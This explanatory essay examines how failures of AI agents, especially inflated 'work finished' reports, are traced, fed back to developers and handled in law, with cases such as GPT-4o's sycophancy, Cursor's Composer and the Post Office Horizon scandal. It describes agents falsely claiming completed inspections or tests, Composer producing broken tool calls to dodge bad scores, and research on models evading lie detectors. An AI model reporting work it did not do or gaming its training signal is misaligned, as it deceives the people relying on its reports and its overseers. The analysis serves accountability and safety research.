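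One collection of 220 failures has fuller records, including each agent's instructions, the messages it received and the replies from its tools. With the full records, an AI agent that could search the log identified the faulty component in 65.9% of cases and the faulty step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the background information about the system, the scores fell to about 54% and 17%. Removing the inputs alone caused most of the drop in the step score.

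Chen and colleagues also kept the systems runnable, so an investigator could change a suspected step and rerun the task from that point. This raised the step score to 33.3%, a fairly small gain given the effort.

### Is there one faulty step to find?

All these scores assume that each failure has one decisive step and that the label marks it correctly. Both assumptions are doubtful.

Suppose the installer had also given the scheduling program a corrupted list of pumps, which would have crashed the program anyway. Correcting just one of the two errors, the tester's report or the list, would not have saved the task. If the definition lets later steps change only as a result of the correction, this log has no decisive error. Zhang, Yin and colleagues say that later actions are adjusted "to ensure correctness", which could mean that the installer's mistake is corrected too. But on that reading,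 any early slip, even a harmless one, would count as decisive, because the agents do everything after it properly.

Yeh and colleagues avoid the problem by letting several steps count as contributing to a failure. A step counts if it is a mistake, is never corrected and helps to cause the failure. They add that labellers can rarely test the 2025 definition, because they cannot rerun the task from the corrected step and must imagine what would have happened. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also accepts several steps per failure. Allowing several steps seems closer to how investigators treat physical accidents, such as the Cruise crash, where a wrong label and a wrong map both contributed.

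Naagarajan and Streif tried to measure how often a decisive step exists. They used simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, where software can replay a run and find the first change that made the customer's goal unreachable. Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) had such a step, though the share ranged from none to 87% across the agents and tasks they examined. In the other failures, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human while it could still have finished the job. Their test is stricter than the 2025 definition, under which stopping too early could itself be a decisive error. Still, much of Greenblatt's complaint was about agents that stop early and claim to have finished, and the faulty step is hard to define in those cases.

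Labellers also disagree about the same log. When two people independently labelled a log for *LongRCA Bench*, they chose the same role 66% of the time and the same step 40% of the time. In 38% of pairs, the steps they chose were more than 20 steps apart. Experts settled the disagreements before the tests, so a model could score above 40%, but the low agreement makes a score of 24% look less poor. The choice of labeller doesn't seem to affect which method is best. Zhang, Feng and colleagues drew 10,000 different combinations of the human labels for 294 logs, and RCTA found the most faulty steps every time.

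High scores can also be misleading. On three of Naagarajan and Streif's sets of logs, a rule that always picks the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. When an agent had given up, the labelling convention treated the point where it did so as the decisive step, and that point was usually near the end. On failures where replay could confirm the decisive step, the rule did little better than chance. It would be useless for the pump-scheduling log, where it would pick the crash.

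Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend reporting how far a method beats the best guess based on position. On the longer Who&When logs, always naming the last step scores about 12%. GPT-4o's best score there with any of the three basic methods was lower, at 8.8%, and o1's 13.8% was only slightly higher. Several newer systems clearly beat the best guess based on position, and one finds about three times as many faulty steps in the shorter logs as always naming the first step does. So the objection invalidates some published results, but it doesn't refute the claim that models have learned to find faulty steps.

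### What the tests leave out

Every log in these collections comes from a task that was already known to have failed. The February log for pump 14 would not have been included, because it ended with a report of success. In October the company would have to find it among all its inspection logs, and any repair and purchasing logs, if it still had them.

Detecting quiet failures is a separate problem, and models aren't necessarily good at it. Naagarajan and Streif asked an AI model from Mistral whether each customer-service run had succeeded, and it called 99% of them failures. Its stated confidence rated a failed run as more suspicious than a successful one only 43% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. A monitor that used the agent's internal activity did so 79% of the time. But when failures are rare, alarms are hard to trust. If 1% of runs fail and the monitor flags one good run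 in ten, only about 6% of its alarms are real.

The tests also end when the task ends. *LongRCA Bench* counts the steps between an error and the end of the log, and Zhang, Feng and colleagues point out that this does not measure the time until anyone could see the failure. An agent might take a hundred further steps in an hour. Nothing in these collections resembles a bearing drying out over eight months while its seal wears and technicians come and go. The cause may also lie outside the log, for example in another firm's library.

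False entries also make attribution harder. Attribution works on the pump-scheduling log because the server wrote its own reply, which contradicts the tester's report. If the tester had written the whole log, it could have left out the failed connection, and nothing in the log would contradict its report. Vendo's notes about supplies it had not obtained had this problem, and only the missing orders could show that the notes were wrong. Chen and colleagues' collection has some protection against false entries, because separate software copied each message as it passed between the agents and their language models. Sapa's handwritten test records provided a similar check on the metal certificates.

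Even correctly finding the faulty step may not lead to a repair. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether correcting the steps their method identifies makes the tasks succeed.

A complete log also helps only if somebody reads it. In 2026 OpenAI reviewed months of its agents' logs. The review covered an incident in June in which an agent accessed Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, which OpenAI did not discover until August. That incident involved an agent's action, not an inflated report, but a false "tests passed" could go unnoticed in an unread log for just as long.

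## Whether the lesson reaches the model

Suppose an engineer at the water company does read the February log for pump 14, finds the sensor error and concludes that the report was inflated. The failure has been traced, but the AI will write the same kind of report next February unless somebody changes something. The water company didn't build the AI. Its inspection system probably runs on a model from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and only the developer can change that model for everyone.

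### Who can change what

| Route | Who controls it | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model so that such reports score badly | Mostly the developer | The task, log, report and outcome of many jobs |
| Add a test that a model must pass before release | The developer, though a customer can test a model before adopting it | A few cases that reproduce the problem |
| Change the model's standing instructions | The developer for all users, the customer for its own system | What kind of report went wrong |
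| Have a person check the work | The customer | Which reports to check, and what the log recorded |

The water company could act on the last two the same afternoon. It could tell the system to write "not inspected" whenever a sensor returns an error, and have a technician compare every tenth report with its log. Neither step would help another water company that uses the same model.

Customers can retrain some models through *fine-tuning*, which is further training of a finished model on their own examples, but their access to it is shrinking. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. A company that runs an open model on its own computers can still retrain it.

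A developer can't retrain on a case it hasn't received, and by default it doesn't receive it. Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on data that businesses send through its programming interface unless they opt in. Anthropic has a similar default for commercial customers, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*, but it may train on conversations that users submit with a feedback button or bug report. It keeps those submitted with the button for up to five years.

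Even a submitted conversation can lack the evidence that the model's report was false. Anthropic leaves out raw content from connectors, which link the model to outside data, unless someone has copied it into the conversation. If the vibration sensor's error reached the model through a connector, Anthropic might receive the claim of a full inspection without the error that contradicts it. Anthropic also removes the customer's identity from feedback and doesn't combine it with the customer's other conversations. Its engineers therefore couldn't trace a complaint in October back to the February inspection unless the company described both.

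These rules protect customers' secrets, and a company can get around them by writing up the whole case and sending it in, but only if it has kept the records. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and Anthropic normally deletes what passes through its programming interface within the same period. There are exceptions, such as organisations' transcripts of some sessions run on employees' own computers, which Anthropic stores for six years by default, according to its *API and data retention*. By October, though, the water company would probably hold the only copy of the log from an ordinary February inspection.

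A developer can act quickly when information does reach it, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor have each described. Each company was describing its own product, and their accounts concern flattery, technical faults and coding behaviour, not inflated work reports.

### A flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

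OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's answers using several reward signals. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and released the update because users liked it. It later called this the wrong decision. Users' approval had helped cause the flattery, so it was poor evidence that the update didn't flatter.

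OpenAI corrected the problem quickly. It finished the release on Friday 25 April, watched how people used the model over the weekend, and changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, also promised changes to training.

The change most relevant to inflated reports was to OpenAI's release process. OpenAI had used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. It then committed to treating deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the usual measurements look good. OpenAI could therefore block a model that often claims to have run tests it never ran, if it checks for such claims.

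Training on approval could also make inflated reports more common. A manager might give a thumbs-up to "bearings sound" and a thumbs-down to "not inspected", and nobody goes back months later to correct the rating. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", in a passage Willison quotes.

### Ambiguous complaints at Anthropic

A few months later, Anthropic took about five weeks after its users' first complaints to find that three faults in the systems that run its Claude models were making some answers worse. The dates come from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) and a notice on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025).

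| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 August | An error starts sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers |
| Early August | Users begin to complain |
| 25–26 August | Anthropic introduces two more faults |
| Late August | Anthropic opens an investigation |
| 31 August | The routing error affects 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour |
| 2 September | Anthropic reverses a change that put stray characters in answers |
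| 4 September | It corrects the routing and begins removing the third fault |
| 12 September | It announces that it has identified the root causes |
| 18 September | The routing correction reaches the last platform |

At first, Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from the normal variation in user feedback. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one good answer in 1,000 draws a complaint, and one bad answer in 50. If 0.8% of answers are bad, complaints rise by only about 15%, which a busy week could also explain. If 16% are bad, complaints quadruple. Actual complaints jumped on 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the jump with that change.

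Anthropic's tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading many of the faulty conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback.

The fault with the most obvious symptom lasted the shortest time. It sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an English answer, and Anthropic reversed it after eight days. The routing error made answers worse without such an obvious symptom, and it lasted 30 days before the first correction. Anthropic was already investigating complaints soon after the stray characters appeared, so the symptom may not fully explain the faster fix. An inflated work report is more like the routing error, because nothing in it looks odd.

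Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous testing of its live systems, but its programming tool, Claude Code, had similar problems in 2026. On 4 March Anthropic reduced how much the model reasoned by default, and it reversed this on 7 April, according to The Decoder. A separate bug lasted from 26 March to 10 April. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to write less, which made the model's code worse, and it withdrew the instruction four days later. Anthropic again found the early complaints hard to tell from normal variation. Changing an instruction is the fastest way for a developer to fix a model's behavior, but this change did harm that Anthropic's tests had not caught.

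According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's staff had been using different versions of the tool than its customers were, and its tests were too narrow to detect a 3% fall in quality. Stella Laurenzo independently analysed 6,852 session files and found that the model had begun editing code sooner and researching less. Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims, but she could look for a pattern across thousands of complete sessions, which a developer that receives scattered complaints often can't do.

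### Cursor's five-hour training cycle

Cursor, whose support bot had invented a rule about devices, has shortened the path from users to training much further. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains its coding model, Composer, on how people respond to it.

Developers usually train such models on simulated programming tasks, but a user is harder to simulate than a computer. Cursor instead collects billions of *tokens*, or fragments of text, from real sessions and converts users' responses into scores. It adjusts the model, tests it for obvious declines and releases the new version. The whole cycle takes about five hours. Users usually respond to Composer's suggested edits within an hour.

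In trials with Composer 1.5, the measure of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But Composer also learned two ways of avoiding bad scores:

- To read a file or run a command, the model has to issue a *tool call*. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid calls, so a broken call on a task that Composer was likely to fail meant no bad score. Composer learned to produce broken calls on such tasks. Cursor began counting them as failures.
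- Composer received no penalty for code it had not written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the scoring.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with under this method, because it is less likely to satisfy real users than to pass a simulated test, and engineers can learn from each attempt what to repair. The argument is persuasive for faults that users or engineers can see, but less so for work like Greenblatt's half-converted program, which passed its tests and would have earned Composer a good score from a user who checked only those tests.

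Cursor expects its agents to take on longer tasks and return to the user only every few hours. Jackson and colleagues think the user's feedback will then be less frequent but clearer, since the user will judge a complete result. Even so, an agent that inspected pump 14 in February would get its score the same day.

### Failures that outlive the model

| Case | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | From a suggested edit to the user's response | Within an hour |
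| GPT-4o | From the start of the release to the first correction | 3 days |
| Anthropic, 2025 | From the first complaints to the announced diagnosis | About 5 weeks |
| Pump 14 (invented) | From the report to the breakdown | 8 months |
| Sapa's aluminium | From the false certificate to the first lost rocket | Nearly 7 years |
| GM's ignition switch | From the approval of the switch to the recall | Almost 12 years |

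The software cases were traced faster, largely because users could see something wrong in the answers themselves. Nobody could tell from the certificate that the joint was weak, and the rocket investigation took ten more years to trace the failure to the certificate.

AI models don't stay in service that long. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists retirement dates, and many model names include the date of the version.

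| Model version | Date in its name | Retirement date | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 7 March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 25 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-4o | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 months |

OpenAI's dates for the GPT models apply to businesses that use its programming interface. OpenAI had already announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to Tech Digest.

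If pump 14's inspection system had run on Opus 4.1 in February 2026, Anthropic would have retired the model about two months before the bearing seized. A seven-year lag would span three to seven model lifetimes of this length.

Retiring a model doesn't necessarily destroy the evidence. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that Anthropic has committed to preserving the *weights* of its retired models, which are the numbers set during training. Anthropic's engineers could in principle run Opus 4.1 again on the February readings, but the water company couldn't, at least on the platforms that Anthropic runs.

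### Can a successor learn the lesson?

The model's retirement still matters, but less so because the developer can use the old failures to improve the next model. A test built from the pump 14 case, with a missing sensor reading and a request for an inspection report, would work on any later model. To build it, the developer would need only the records of the case.

Old failures are also more informative if models pass their habits on. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. It rose further with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found the source. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". In training that personality, OpenAI had unknowingly given higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures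 like goblins.

The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused the model's answers as training examples. OpenAI later found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's training data. A developer that trains a new model on an old one's work could pass on inflated reports in the same way if it doesn't check them against the evidence.

OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so it also had the habit of mentioning goblins, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress it. The lesson came too late for GPT-5.5, though it was useful to a later model. Mentions of goblins are also easy to count with a word search, whereas someone has to compare a report with the log to recognise that it is inflated.

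The reply is therefore strongest when the lesson is general and the records still exist. A finding that models tend to claim full inspections when data are missing could remain useful for years, while a finding that one model misread one maker's sensor may be useless by the time it arrives. With a lag as long as Sapa's, though, even the feedback that Anthropic stores for up to five years would be deleted before the first failure.

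### Punishing only the reports that come to light

Even if the developer receives traced cases and trains the model to avoid inflated reports, it can penalise only those that somebody has caught. The rest look like good work, so training may reward them.

In an invented example, an AI system could not inspect a pump properly. If it falsely reports a full inspection, it scores 1 if nobody catches the false report and −2 if somebody does. If it honestly reports "not inspected", it scores 0.6, because customers find that less satisfying.

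| Report | Chance that somebody catches it | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | – | 0.6 |
| Inflated, and the log contradicts it | 50% | 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 |
| Inflated, and the log has no sign of the problem | 5% | 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.85 |

Training on these scores would discourage false reports that the log contradicts, but it would favour well-hidden false reports over honest ones. The recorded number of inflated reports would fall, and the developer might think it had solved the problem. Something similar happened with Cursor's Composer, when the scoring missed broken tool calls and training made them more common.

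Honesty would score best here if the chance of catching a dishonest report rose above about 13%, if an honest report scored more than 0.85, or if the penalty were worse than −7. But a heavy penalty also punishes any honest report that a reviewer wrongly flags, and it could teach the model to avoid difficult work.

Breakdowns alone would not raise the chance enough, because at the failure rates assumed earlier, only 10% of inflated reports precede one. Breakdowns do have one advantage over reviewers, since the wording of a report cannot affect whether a bearing seizes. But the company still needs a truthful log to tell an inflated report from an honest one.

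Experimental evidence is mixed. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained language models using a lie detector, a program that classifies answers as truthful or deceptive. Their dataset had 65,000 examples with paired truthful and deceptive answers. The risk was that a model would learn to fool the detector instead of becoming honest.

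With one training method, in which the model tries out new answers and receives scores for them, some models evaded the detector and still deceived more than 85% of the time. But the same method produced honest models when the detector caught a large enough share of lies, or when training kept the model close enough to its original behaviour. Another method, in which the model learns from a fixed collection of answers, consistently kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates.

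Cundy and Gleave studied deceptive answers, not reports of finished work that led to failures months later. But their results suggest that a developer shouldn't train on the false reports it catches unless it catches a large share of them, and that it should keep a separate check that isn't used in training. Random audits could serve as this check if the auditors inspect the pump as well as the log. The water company can also avoid the problem by having its software print each sensor's status beside the AI's conclusion, so that the AI can't hide that a reading is missing.

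## Who must prove that the computer was wrong

A company can learn from a false report only after somebody has shown that it is false. If the supplier disputes this, the law decides who has to prove their case. For nearly two decades, people who ran local post offices in Britain had to prove that an accounting system called Horizon was wrong, while the other side held the records of its faults. Horizon was ordinary software and not AI, so this case too is only a precedent.

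### The Post Office's missing money

*Subpostmasters* run branch post offices under contract to the government-owned Post Office. In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, a computer system from ICL, in their branches. Fujitsu later absorbed ICL. Every four or five weeks, each subpostmaster compared the cash and stock in the branch with the amounts Horizon had calculated. If the branch held less than Horizon's figure, the Post Office usually blamed the subpostmaster's carelessness or dishonesty. It made many subpostmasters repay the difference and prosecuted others.

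Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting on evidence from Horizon, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Lloyd reported in *Post Office scandal* that some went to prison, others lost everything, and some took their own lives.

The prosecutions benefited from a legal presumption that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. The UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums this up as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise.

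A 1984 law used to require a party that wanted to use computer evidence to show that the computer had been working properly, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*. The Post Office lobbied against this requirement. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing it, and the repeal took effect in 2000, according to the Law Gazette.

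There was a sensible reason for the change, since courts would waste a great deal of time if an expert had to vouch for the computer behind every phone bill. The Law Commission also thought that most computer errors were either immediately obvious or caused by someone typing in wrong data. But Fraser (2019), the High Court judge who eventually examined Horizon, found in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* that some of the system's bugs had gone undiscovered for years.

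The presumption is also misleading when a dispute begins with an unusual result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 branches balance their accounts in one month. Horizon wrongly shows a shortfall in five of them and correctly shows one in another five, where somebody has stolen money. Horizon's results are correct for 99.95% of the branches, but half of the shortfalls it shows are false, and only shortfalls lead to prosecution.

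### Why subpostmasters could not get the error records

A subpostmaster could overturn the presumption with evidence of a fault, but had access to very little. Branches could see their own transaction logs for only 42 days, later 60. A fuller record included keystrokes, but the Post Office had to request it from Fujitsu, which charged for such requests. No subpostmaster could see whether other branches had the same problem.

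Fujitsu could see this in its Known Error Log and in separate records called PEAKs, where its engineers noted how they had investigated each fault. When a group of subpostmasters sued, the Post Office told the High Court in October 2017 that the log was irrelevant and outside its control. Its barrister, relying on what Fujitsu had told the Post Office, gave the example of a printer that worked only if you kicked it.

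Both claims were wrong. Fraser found that the Post Office had a right to the log under its contract with Fujitsu, and that the log appeared to be a comprehensive record of the errors Fujitsu knew about. The log came to light because the Post Office's barrister suggested, as a compromise, that the two sides' computer experts could inspect it. The subpostmasters' expert, Jason Coyne, noticed that it referred to PEAKs. Two weeks before the experts' reports were due, the Post Office handed over more than 218,000 PEAKs. After the trial ended, it disclosed about 5,000 more log entries, which Fujitsu had said it no longer had.

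### How the High Court established the faults

Fraser checked the fault records against the subpostmasters' accounts of what had happened. One of them, Adrees Latif, had moved £2,000 between two terminals in his branch, and the money disappeared from Horizon's accounts. The Post Office replied that this could not have happened if he had followed the correct steps, though it had trusted him to train other subpostmasters. The problem he described was very similar to a known bug that had affected a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland.

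Even the Post Office's expert accepted that there was strong evidence that at least 12 bugs had caused lasting errors in branch accounts. In December 2019 Fraser ruled that the original Horizon, in use until 2010, was "not remotely robust". He found that its replacement was only slightly better until a 2017 upgrade. He did not decide what had caused any particular shortfall.

Fraser also found that Fujitsu's staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and that these could look like the subpostmaster's own. Fujitsu kept no logs of its most powerful form of access before 2009. From then until July 2015, the logs recorded only when someone had logged on and off, not what that person had changed.

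Nobody could work out how often Horizon had caused a shortfall, because Fujitsu's engineers had closed many fault records with misleading codes. They coded some faults as user error even though the notes in those records had ruled it out. Anyone who counted the codes would have overestimated how often subpostmasters were at fault.

Horizon misreported the accounts, and people vouched for its reliability. Its figures were not inflated reports, because they included no claim that any work had been finished or tested. The engineers' codes were closer to inflated reports, because each one recorded the result of a finished investigation, and some made the software look safer than the evidence in the same file supported. An AI system that inspects a pump and then reports on the inspection would both produce the record and vouch for it.

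### What the inquiry and the government have concluded

An Act of Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024. By the end of September 2026 the Horizon compensation schemes had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 people, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

The public inquiry published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. The volume was mainly about the harm to subpostmasters and their compensation, but the inquiry also concluded that Post Office bosses should have known Horizon was faulty but "maintained the fiction that its ..." (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*).

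The other five volumes are to cover the history of Horizon from the beginning. In July 2026 the inquiry's chair wrote that they were still "some months away" (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). He was sending warnings to the people and organisations he intended to criticise, who have a right to respond before he publishes. The police are waiting for the final report before they recommend any charges, according to *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* on the blog Post Office Scandal.

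The government has been cautious about changing the presumption. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how the rule was working. It suggested that courts might need to treat evidence generated by software differently from text messages or social media posts. Mayer Brown wrote that the ministry's proposals involved keeping the presumption. Researchers at Probable Futures argued in reply that prosecutors and software developers should have to prove that a system is reliable.

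In its UK Government press release, the ministry gave a reason to doubt that this would be enough. It blamed the miscarriages of justice on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and said that no change to the presumption can stop someone from misleading a court. That is a good point, because even under the old rule the Post Office could have called a Fujitsu witness to say that Horizon worked. But the defendant's lawyer could then have asked that witness what faults Fujitsu knew about, whereas under the presumption the defendant first had to find some reason to think Horizon had faults.

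### The EU's rules on defective software

The EU has moved part of the burden of proof in civil claims to manufacturers. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), software counts as a product, and its developer can be liable for a defect even if it was not careless. The rules apply to products that first reach the market after 8 December 2026. They exclude free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. According to National Law Review's *EU Publishes New Product Liability Directive*, the stated reason for the shift is that manufacturers know more about their products than the people those products injure.

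Claimants must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. But once a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. Several presumptions can also help the claimant, but the defendant may rebut all of them.

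| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
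| Proof is excessively difficult, but the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

These rules would not have helped a subpostmaster on trial, because they cover claims for compensation and not prosecutions.

### One breakdown and one lost customer

Suppose what happened to pump 14 happens again in an EU country in 2028, with an inspection system that first went on sale that January. This time a pipe also bursts when the bearing seizes, and the water ruins the furniture in a woman's flat. She can use the directive to claim against the AI's developer. The water company can't use it to claim for its pump, because the directive covers only individuals' losses and excludes property used only for business.

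The developer might argue that she is complaining about false information, which is not a product according to the directive's preamble. She could answer that the software was supposed to find failing pumps, and that courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent damage has failed to do so. Her argument seems stronger, but the directive is too new for courts to have settled the question.

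She would then need the log with the sensor error. If the developer has it and refuses to hand it over, the court will presume that the software was defective. But the duty to disclose covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so the presumption may not apply if the developer deleted its copy after 30 days under its normal policy. The water company may have another copy, but unless she is also suing the company, whether she can get it depends on national law.

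If the log is gone, she can ask for the presumption for difficult cases, but she still has to show that a defect is likely. On the invented figures used earlier, the chance that the report was inflated is 21% after one breakdown, but about 93% if an engineer kept the bearing and found months of wear. The directive doesn't define "likely" as a percentage, but the second figure would help her much more, so she still depends on somebody having kept the hardware.

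If she proves her case, the developer can't reduce what it owes her by arguing that the water company should have checked the report, because another party's mistake doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability to the injured person. That removes some of the legal benefit of blaming the user, as Amazon and Meta did in public.

Suppose an AI coding agent falsely tells a payroll software company that it has tested an update. The update fails, and a business customer leaves. The directive gives neither the payroll company nor its customer a claim, because both are companies, nobody is hurt and no private property is damaged. The payroll company would have to rely on its contract with the AI supplier or on other national law. It would usually have to prove the fault, and it would also need to show that the customer left because of the update. The contract might limit how much it could recover.

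### Time limits

An injured person has three years to start a claim under the directive, counted from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. This helps when those facts take a long time to emerge.

But the right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, even if nobody has discovered the defect. The limit is 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear. If the developer substantially modifies the product, the ten years start again for the modified version, which could matter for AI systems that change often. NASA announced its findings on Sapa's aluminium about 17 years after the false certificate. Someone who took that long to trace property damage to a defective product would be too late to claim compensation.

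### How long logs must last

The EU's AI Act (2024) requires certain "high-risk" systems to record events automatically. Both the provider and the organisation using the system must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Someone with ten years to sue may therefore find that the evidence has already been deleted. High-risk systems include safety components used in supplying water, so an AI that inspects pumps might qualify. An AI that reads contracts or writes ordinary payroll software generally would not.

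An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classified by their use, such as those in water supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules, such as lifts.

| Record | How long it lasts | Available after 8 months (pump 14)? | After nearly 7 years (first rocket)? | After almost 12 years (GM)? |
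|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subpostmaster's transaction log | 42 days, later 60 | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's abuse-monitoring log | Up to 30 days by default | No | No | No |
| Log from a high-risk AI system | At least 6 months | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Technical documents for a high-risk AI system | 10 years after it reaches the market | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Sapa's handwritten test results | Some lasted well over a decade | Yes | Yes | Some |

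In the example from 2028, the water company could delete the February log in August, two months before the bearing seizes. The technical documents would still exist, but they describe how the developer built and tested the system, not what happened to pump 14. Six months is only the minimum, though, and if each pump is inspected once a year, a suitable period for keeping logs would presumably last at least until the next inspection.

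The AI Act also requires providers to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider generally has up to 15 days after learning of the incident, but only ten for a death and two for a major infrastructure disruption. It must investigate, and it must tell the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later study of the causes.

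This duty could preserve valuable evidence, but the provider has to report only when it has established a link to its AI system or found that one is reasonably likely. Somebody must therefore have already partly traced the failure. If the repair crew blames bad luck, the provider may never hear about pump 14. The payroll company's lost customer would not count as a serious incident.

### California's ban on blaming an autonomous AI

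Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A company that sends customers false safety reports can't escape liability by saying its AI wrote them without instructions.

AB 316 makes it harder for defendants to blame the AI, but the injured person still has to prove the case, including that the AI's output caused the harm. Defendants can also argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly at fault, such as the employee who was supposed to check the AI's report and accepted it.

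### Does liability make companies less candid?

People who expect to be sued have good reasons to write less down, admit less and let lawyers control the investigation. More liability could therefore make failures harder to trace. The Post Office's conduct seems to support this objection. It called the subpostmasters' lawsuit "an existential threat" and spent more than £100 million resisting their attempts to prove that Horizon was at fault, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*.

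In July 2016, less than three months after the lawsuit began, the Post Office's chief executive asked for a point-by-point review of a blogger's claims about Horizon. Later the same day, a senior colleague told the staff involved to "stand down". The reason is unknown, because the Post Office blacked out much of the email exchange before giving it to the court. Fraser could think of no good reason for stopping the review.

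But the Post Office was defensive before anyone sued. In November 2015 one of its managers listed a "failure to be open and honest when issues arise" among the lessons learned. For years the Post Office had the presumption on its side and little reason to fear a claim, yet it still wasn't candid. Without the lawsuit, the subpostmasters' expert would probably never have seen the Known Error Log.

Aviation offers a way to reduce the conflict by separating safety investigations from decisions about blame. Under international rules, the only purpose of an aircraft accident investigation is to prevent future accidents. US law bars people from using NTSB accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, although lawyers can still gather the underlying facts themselves. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for pilots and other aviation workers. Someone who reports an unintentional violation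 within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

Separating safety investigations from decisions about blame doesn't prevent anyone from being held responsible. The NTSB investigated Uber's fatal crash to learn how to prevent another, and prosecutors still charged the safety driver. The separation also wouldn't protect a company that hid evidence, as long as courts could still demand the original records.

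The aviation model is harder to apply to ordinary AI failures because it relies on an independent agency with the power to collect evidence, and no such agency will investigate a lost payroll customer. A company could adopt part of the model by letting employees admit, without punishment, that they had accepted an AI's report unchecked. It would also have to keep the AI's logs where neither the employees nor the AI could alter them.
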